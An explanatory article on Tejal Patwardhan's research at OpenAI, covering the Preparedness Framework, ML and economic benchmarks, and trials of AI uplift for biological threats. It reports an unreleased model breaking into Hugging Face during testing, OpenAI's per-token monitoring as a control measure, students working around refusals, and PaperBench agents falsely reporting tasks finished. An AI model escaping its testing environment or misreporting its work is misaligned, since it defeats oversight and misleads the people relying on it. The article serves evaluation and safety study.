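# Tejal Patwardhan's research at OpenAI on biological risk, economic value and emergent misalignment

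## Patwardhan's role at OpenAI and how the Preparedness team tests models

Tejal Patwardhan is a researcher at OpenAI and was an early member of its Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Patwardhan's published work includes a 2024 trial of whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats, four benchmarks of technical and professional work (MLE-bench, PaperBench, SWE-Lancer and GDPval), and a 2025 paper on why training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave more broadly. Patwardhan led or co-led some of these projects and was one of many authors on others.

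Patwardhan graduated from Harvard in 2020 and was already on the Preparedness team when OpenAI announced it in 2023, led by the MIT professor Aleksander Madry. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning and put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in charge. Patwardhan then began managing the team day to day, according to a story in The Information, cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A professional profile from September 2026 gives Patwardhan's job only as "research @openai", so Patwardhan's current team is unclear.

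The Preparedness team's status is also unclear. Candela left the post in early 2025, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Decisions about risk went to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee under Sandhini Agarwal. Late that year, OpenAI was advertising for a new Head of Preparedness. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, for the Russian technology site iXBT, that other units had taken over the work on cyber threats, biological risks and loss of control. The disagreement may partly be about what is called the Preparedness team, since OpenAI had already divided the work among several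 teams in 2025.

### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks from its models and tying safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and called it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). That version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (how much a model can do without human direction), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

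OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. It lists three "Tracked Categories" of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is no longer on the list. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would address that risk through its terms of service, for instance by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

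OpenAI now uses two capability thresholds, and All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes its definitions of them. A model reaches High capability if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability if it could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development.

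Version 2 is looser than the old rule in one respect, because it lets OpenAI release a high-risk model with adequate safeguards. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune noted that OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Much therefore depends on the word "sufficiently". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. A critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version much clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models with extra training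 in risky fields such as bioengineering.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still the public version in late 2026. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced a rewrite on 18 August, saying that a document mostly dating from 2023 no longer fits the systems it builds.

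In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards that day. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early evidence also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

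OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. With the right tools and access, GPT-6.2 Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The model is now public despite the rating.

OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Better-drafted thresholds would not fix this weakness, because safeguards that depend on a model's capability require that capability to be measured accurately. Perhaps for that reason, OpenAI brought in outside assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will independently assess the alignment of its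 models, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### From a feared harm to a score

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Many tasks relevant to severe risks take hours and many steps, so researchers test agents, which are models that work through a task using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Scaffolding is the software and prompts that let a model act as an agent.

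One fear is that AI will automate AI research. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) worry that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone can understand the effects. Nobody can test for that outcome directly, but researchers can pick work that such an agent would have to be good at, such as training models and debugging experiments, and collect examples for which they can tell success from failure. They then score an agent on those examples.

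The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety report for the first models released under version 2, describes the next step, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of the preparedness evaluations. This review involves judgement. Chan and colleagues propose their benchmark as a measure of model autonomy under the Preparedness Framework, but they don't give a score at which a model becomes dangerous. They say only that they believe a model able to solve "a large fraction" of the tasks could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks.

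### MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped the ones that Kaggle's users had set up, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Leaving aside the time to train models, they judged that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the 75 and more than ten hours for 15.

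For each competition, the agent gets the description and the data and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It must train a model, use it to predict the hidden answers for a test set, and submit the predictions as a file. Grading code then scores them using the original competition's measure of accuracy. Since Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, Chan and colleagues usually had to make a new test set from the public training data.

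The human baseline comes from Kaggle's leaderboards. The grader finds where the agent's result would have placed and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires a top 10% finish in competitions with a thousand or more teams and a top 40% finish in those with fewer than a hundred. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A score of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, as only nine people have each won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions.

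The best agent at release, OpenAI's o1-preview with scaffolding called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle competitions, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. To measure the effect of more attempts, Chan and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one medal in k attempts from a larger number of runs. If c of n runs on a competition won a medal, the chance that k runs drawn at random include a winner is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Averaged over the competitions, o1-preview's score rose to 34.1% with eight attempts, so the limit of what the model could do was at least twice its single-attempt score.

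The comparison with human contestants is rough because they often had weeks or months to work, while the agents could use newer methods than many contestants had.

A more serious worry is contamination. A model may have seen the answers in training, because the competitions and many winning solutions are public. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's pages, using the probability it gave to each successive token of the text, and found no link between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise their origin, and GPT-4o won medals at almost the same rate, 8.4% compared with 8.5% for the original descriptions. This is decent evidence that contamination didn't inflate GPT-4o's results, but Chan and colleagues don't guarantee the same for later models and suggest adding new competitions regularly.

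The original MLE-bench scores are now out of date, though researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) again found that the same model can perform very differently under different scaffolding. A newer medal rate means little unless researchers also report the scaffolding, the time limit and the number of attempts.

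Patwardhan co-authored the MLE-bench paper but did not lead the work. The paper lists Patwardhan tenth of twelve authors and marks seven others as equal contributors.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks an agent to reproduce the results of a recent machine learning paper from scratch, without the original authors' code. This is harder than a Kaggle competition, which gives contestants a clear problem, clean data and a score to improve, because research seldom offers any of these. The benchmark uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected for special presentation.

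Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree, because a single judgment of whether the agent replicated the paper would be too coarse. The top of the tree is the replication of the paper's core contributions. The levels below divide this into individual contributions, then more specific outcomes, and finally single requirements, such as training a particular model with the settings given in the paper's appendix. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

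The smallest parts are pass or fail. Each tests whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it, so an agent that passes only the heavier of two parts weighted 3 and 1 scores 75% on that branch. Before grading, the researchers rerun the agent's code on a fresh machine, which guards against an agent typing in the expected numbers.

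Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. For each requirement, they gave it the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files. To test the judge, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared its grades with their own. It achieved an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it caught. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

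The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on roughly one requirement in six. If these errors are random, many will cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but consistent leniency towards plausible-looking code would inflate scores. The researchers acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert. They published the hand-graded set so that others can build and check better judges, and called for tests with submissions designed to fool the judges.

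Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) scored highest in the main comparison, with 21.0% to o1's 13.2%. Most models stopped early, either reporting that the job was finished or giving up. When Starace and colleagues changed the scaffolding so that agents could not stop early and had to work in small steps, o1 overtook Claude, rising to 24.4% while Claude fell to 16.1%.

The researchers recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning as a human baseline. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The model wrote a lot of code quickly and was ahead at first, but it then failed to improve the code and made little progress after the first hour. The people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it sets their best attempt against the model's average and they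 were free to use AI assistants.

Patwardhan is the last of the paper's thirteen authors and one of the eight it lists as equal contributors. It credits her with a larger share of the work than MLE-bench does, although Starace is the first author and contact.

Cost has shaped how others use PaperBench. One run of o1 over all 20 papers cost about $8,000, before grading. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. They warn that its scores correlate only weakly with those on the full benchmark (0.48 for o1), but later researchers have used it anyway. The experiments in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) use a reduced set of Code-Dev papers and stop the agents after an hour, so their results cannot update the original 21.0% score.

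OpenAI's February 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, lists both benchmarks among the work of a team that helps to steer "training, safety, and launch decisions". Another version of the advertisement, with the same title, places the job in the group that trains the company's agents. Tests of whether a model can do AI research are equally useful for warning of risks and for improving models.

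## The 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats

By 2023, several groups had shown that models such as GPT-4 could produce dangerous biological information. But much of that information is also on the internet, so a worrying answer from a model doesn't prove that the model adds to the risk. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to measure uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they already had. In AI safety research, "uplift" usually means a gain in ability that could be harmful, while researchers who study human performance use it for any improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each trial by its design instead of using the term.

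OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. Patwardhan is the first of its 13 authors, which suggests a leading role, although OpenAI doesn't list who did what. The team hoped to build a "tripwire", a test that would show when a new model required more caution and further testing.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They split each group at random, giving 25 people access to only the internet and 25 access to both the internet and GPT-4. People in the GPT-4 groups did not have to use the model, and a few never did.

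The experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI reserved this version for research, and the experts could use it only at a secure site, without their phones and with someone watching their screens. The students used the ordinary GPT-4 with its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of an attack, from the idea to carrying it out. Participants attempted all five, in random order, during a session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so that no participant would leave knowing how to make any one weapon. Participants answered in writing and did no laboratory work.

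An expert from Gryphon graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. The expert gave separate scores for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. A second expert confirmed the grades, and the researchers checked them again with an automated grader. They also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

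### What the researchers found

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. Innovation scores were low with or without the model, and GPT-4 didn't save time or make the tasks seem easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

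OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it chose as a possible sign of danger. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences weren't significant either.

The trial can't establish that experts get more out of GPT-4 than students do, because the experts also had a more helpful model. An automated check found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and students spent time trying to get round the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than the researchers had intended, with a median age of 25.

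Some of the gain in completeness scores may also reflect a difference in note-taking. Language models write long answers, while people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

The accuracy scores are also flawed, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake but got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI chose this rule because an early failure would stop a real attempt, but it loses information about what participants learned from the model.

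### The statistics

Researchers use a significance test to work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. They usually call a result significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which compare two averages and test for a difference in only one direction. This made an improvement easier to detect than two-sided tests would have.

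Correcting for multiple comparisons made statistical significance much harder to reach. OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, on each task, in each group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, though OpenAI doesn't give the exact number it corrected for. If GPT-4 had no effect and 50 such tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

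A Bonferroni correction limits false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

The price is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a paper on trials with several outcomes, notes that corrections of this kind raise the risk of false negatives. For two groups of n people, the smallest effect that a one-sided test will detect with 80% power is roughly

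d = (z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores vary between people. The value of z is 1.64 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.09 for a threshold of 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, the stricter threshold raises d from about 0.7 to about 1.1.

If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, GPT-4 would have to add about 2.2 points, two and a half times the experts' average gain, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The correction reduced the chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations from 80% to about 25%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 65 people in each arm. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and said that cost, time and the danger of spreading hazardous information had limited the number of participants.

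According to a footnote, the difference would have been statistically significant if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy and so hadn't adjusted for multiple comparisons. OpenAI gives no p-value for this test and doesn't make clear whether the result applies to the experts, the students or both.

The looser threshold is part of the explanation, but a total over five tasks is also less noisy than a score on one. If people's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their five-task average is √((1 + 4 × 0.3)/5), or about 0.66, times that of a single task. A gain of half a standard deviation on every task is then a gain of about 0.75 standard deviations in the average, which 25 people per arm are enough to detect at the 0.05 level. The same data can therefore show a significant gain overall but not on any single task.

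### Was "at most a mild uplift" fair?

OpenAI's main finding was that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in February 2024 that the data were much more worrying than that. Marcus thought the Bonferroni correction was the wrong choice. It makes sense when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI started with an obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought the company had hidden a significant result, probably by accident.

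Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test, but OpenAI reported dozens of comparisons, and testing all of them without a correction would likely have produced false positives. The usual solution is to name one main outcome before collecting data, test it at 0.05, and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons. OpenAI doesn't mention choosing a main outcome in advance in its write-up, so the uncorrected result in the footnote is only suggestive. The larger follow-up Marcus called for, with experts and a single preregistered test, would have settled the question.

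Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few more able people, it would tend to lead on all five. Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

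The researchers warned against relying on statistical significance because most modern statistical practice aims to prevent false positives, while in tests for dangerous capabilities "false negatives are potentially much more costly". They also wrote that the version of GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' access to information about biological threats, a more worrying conclusion than their headline finding.

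In response to this concern, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that trials of harmful uplift have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also recommend reporting p-values both with and without strict corrections such as Bonferroni, because these corrections "can hide real risks". To claim that a model is safe, they say, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance.

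OpenAI did nothing of this kind, so its data don't support the words "at most" in its summary. "Mild" is a reasonable description of average gains of less than one point out of ten, but with 25 people per arm, those averages have a wide margin of error. If the experts' gain of 0.88 was only just significant without the correction, its standard error was about 0.5 points, and a true gain of nearly 2 points would also fit the data. OpenAI did say in its next sentence that the finding wasn't conclusive. Some readers dropped that caveat. A forum post about the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of attacks, although its text did mention that the sample was too small to detect small effects.

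Nobody knew how much uplift would be dangerous, either. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't translate a gain on its scale into a level of risk. Better statistics would have given a more precise estimate of the gain, but wouldn't have shown how dangerous it was.

### The RAND study

About a week before OpenAI published its study, the research institute RAND released a similar one with a more reassuring conclusion. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three people play attackers and write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores.

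The teams with models averaged 3.30 points and the others 3.52, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.64). No team produced a workable plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that, as of summer 2023, models could not usefully assist in planning a biological attack.

The study by Mouton and colleagues is weaker evidence than OpenAI's, because its comparison group had only four teams. The reported t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect of using a model anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. The models also refused many questions. An extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues put this down to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. They thought a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model.

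OpenAI saw some benefit where RAND saw none, and suggested that this might be because it used a model without refusals, a larger sample, and different tasks and scoring. But the results don't really conflict, since both are compatible with a modest gain. Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, because RAND tested only planning and OpenAI only access to information.

In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) took a very different view, arguing from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show what a model can provide, but measuring uplift requires comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't.

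### OpenAI's move to High in 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might pose a higher biological risk. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Fortune (2025) that the company was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". He also said that even 99% performance would not be sufficient in this field. In its 2024 study, Patwardhan's team had also chosen to test access to information about known threats rather than new ones.

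The following month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework. For biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

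OpenAI significantly changed how it dealt with uncertainty between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, it described an inconclusive result as "at most" a mild uplift. In 2025, it acted as though the danger might be real because it couldn't rule it out, so the High classification isn't a measurement of uplift. The 2025 approach fits the earlier warning about false negatives much better.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

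Later trials have found large gains on written and computer-based tasks, and much smaller or uncertain ones in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

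The study was small and only partly randomised. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, while 47 with science backgrounds usually did one task each. Still, the effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Better answers to biology questions don't necessarily lead to better attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts. Of these, 139 worked on biological scenarios and the rest on chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced.

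The researchers found no material uplift in biology, though experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans written with its help. Only the radiological scenarios met their standard for uplift, and they no longer did after Amazon added safeguards. This demanding standard required a gain of at least 10% of the scale's range that was significant after a Bonferroni correction, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising. By that rule, the experts' 0.88-point gain in accuracy in OpenAI's study would have fallen just short of the required 0.9 points, whatever its p-value. The criticism by Vaccaro and colleagues therefore applies here too, although the much larger sample makes this null result more informative than those from 2024.

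*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with safety filters switched off. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Three of the tasks made up the main sequence, which 5.2% of participants with models completed, compared with 6.6% of those without (p = 0.759).

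As in OpenAI's study, the main result is uncertain. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibility of no benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

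The trial had too little statistical power, despite careful planning. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the main sequence, but only nine of the 153 participants did. At such low completion rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran an even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave ten employees without laboratory experience a standard procedure to complete. Four of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five without it, though staff helped people who got stuck. They concluded that studies like theirs should give up on significance tests and record in detail where people succeed and fail.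 Such records would show how models help, but they wouldn't give a company a clear rule for when to add safeguards.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, since both groups in their trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, likewise describes hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts and the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. It adds that the size of the gain may depend on how much people already know.

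Both laboratory trials recruited novices, so neither tested Marcus's main worry, that models help people who are already experts. Newer models have also come out since the trials. Hong's participants mostly used models from mid-2025, and those at Los Alamos used one from 2024.

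## SWE-Lancer and GDPval as measures of paid work

SWE-Lancer and GDPval test models on work that clients and employers pay for. SWE-Lancer came first, in February 2025. Its four authors are Samuel Miserendino, Michele Wang, Patwardhan and Johannes Heidecke, in that order. The benchmark scores a model by the freelance fees its code would have earned. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which describes a later, similar benchmark, SWE-Lancer contains over 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. The leading models of the time failed most of them.

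Scoring in dollars gives expensive jobs more weight. A model that completes nine $100 jobs and fails one $2,000 job completes 90% of the jobs but earns only 31% of the money. Fees are a reasonable guide to value because a real client agreed to pay them, but they leave out the time the client spends describing the job and checking the result. SWE-Lancer covers only software. GDPval covers far more occupations, and its paper estimates the cost of checking.

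### How GDPval works

OpenAI released GDPval on 25 September 2025. In its announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI presented it as the next step after MLE-bench, PaperBench and SWE-Lancer. Patwardhan led the work and is the GDPval paper's first and corresponding author. Nine of the paper's 19 authors, including Patwardhan, are listed as equal contributors.

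Economists usually study the effects of AI through adoption and growth figures. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that these figures arrive late, because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing what models can do may give an earlier signal.

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail, where they took four. They used GPT-4o to label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for how frequent, important and relevant each task was. The 44 occupations include lawyers, software developers, registered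 nurses, concierges and private detectives. People in these occupations earn a combined total of about $3 trillion a year.

Experts from each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. A model screened the tasks for obvious problems, and at least three people reviewed each one. One reviewer worked in the same occupation and checked that a colleague could do the task with the information provided.

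GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published five per occupation as the gold subset, and its headline results are based on these 220 tasks. Half of them take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

Experts in the relevant occupation graded the gold subset by ranking unlabelled deliverables, one from a person and one or more from models. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to the human's. OpenAI often adds ties, which raises the score. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

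The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half", then corrected it to "just under half" in a later version of the paper. Claude was particularly good at layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

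The win rate of OpenAI's own models rose quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o (spring 2024) to 39.0% for GPT-5 (summer 2025). By the paper's definition, neither figure counts ties. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, OpenAI wrote in its report that the gains were accelerating, but the published paper calls the trend roughly linear. The paper covers only four OpenAI models, too few to show which description is right.

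The experts often disagreed. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Pairs of human graders averaged 71% agreement, compared with the 50% expected if both picked winners by tossing a coin. An automated grader based on GPT-5 reached 66% agreement with the humans.

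The five-point gap between the automated grader and a person is an average. The grader agreed less well with humans when it judged OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Agreement was highest for weak models, but it is also easiest to achieve there. If two graders each reject a model's work 87.5% of the time, they will agree in 78% of cases by chance alone. OpenAI still recommends human grading, and marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader.

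Part of a model's score depends on presentation. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them. This instruction and some changes to the scaffolding together raised its win rate by about five percentage points. More reasoning raised the win rate by as much as 6.1 points. OpenAI also gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training, which improved its GDPval performance. A rise in the score may therefore reflect better preparation for tasks like these as well as a more capable model.

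### How much time a model saves

OpenAI's announcement said that leading models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. As OpenAI acknowledged, those figures cover only the model's running time and fees. In the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

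T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time needed to review its work, H is the time the professional would take alone, and w is the win rate without ties. On the gold subset, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a w of 0.39, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional works 1.12 times faster with GPT-5 than without it. If nobody had to check the work, the figure would be 90 times.

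A single try saves time only if T is less than H, which means that w must be greater than (M + R)/H. For GPT-5 this is 113.5/404, or about 28%. GPT-4o fell well short of that and would have slowed the professional down. The paper gives these estimates for OpenAI's models, where a number below 1 means that using the model takes longer:

| Model | Win rate, without ties | Speed gain with no review | Speed gain with one try | Speed gain with repeated tries |
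|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking the model until it produces something good enough, which takes (M + R)/w minutes on average. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes. But this uses the same win rate for every task, when some tasks are much harder for a model than others. If GPT-5 had a 68% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its average would still be 39%, but the expected time would rise to about 650 minutes. A sensible professional would give up on the hard tasks sooner, so the true figure would be lower.

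The one-try estimate understates the time a professional would spend redoing failed work, because it multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, and models did worse on longer tasks. If weighting tasks by length lowered GPT-5's win rate to 28%, there would be no saving.

Other assumptions make the model look worse than it is. These are that the professional starts from scratch even when a quick correction might be enough, and never gets better at using the model. The estimate also leaves out the time a manager would spend reviewing a human's work. The paper's summary statistics give a longer average for the same tasks, 9.49 hours instead of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours). With that figure, the gain from one try would be about 1.24 times.

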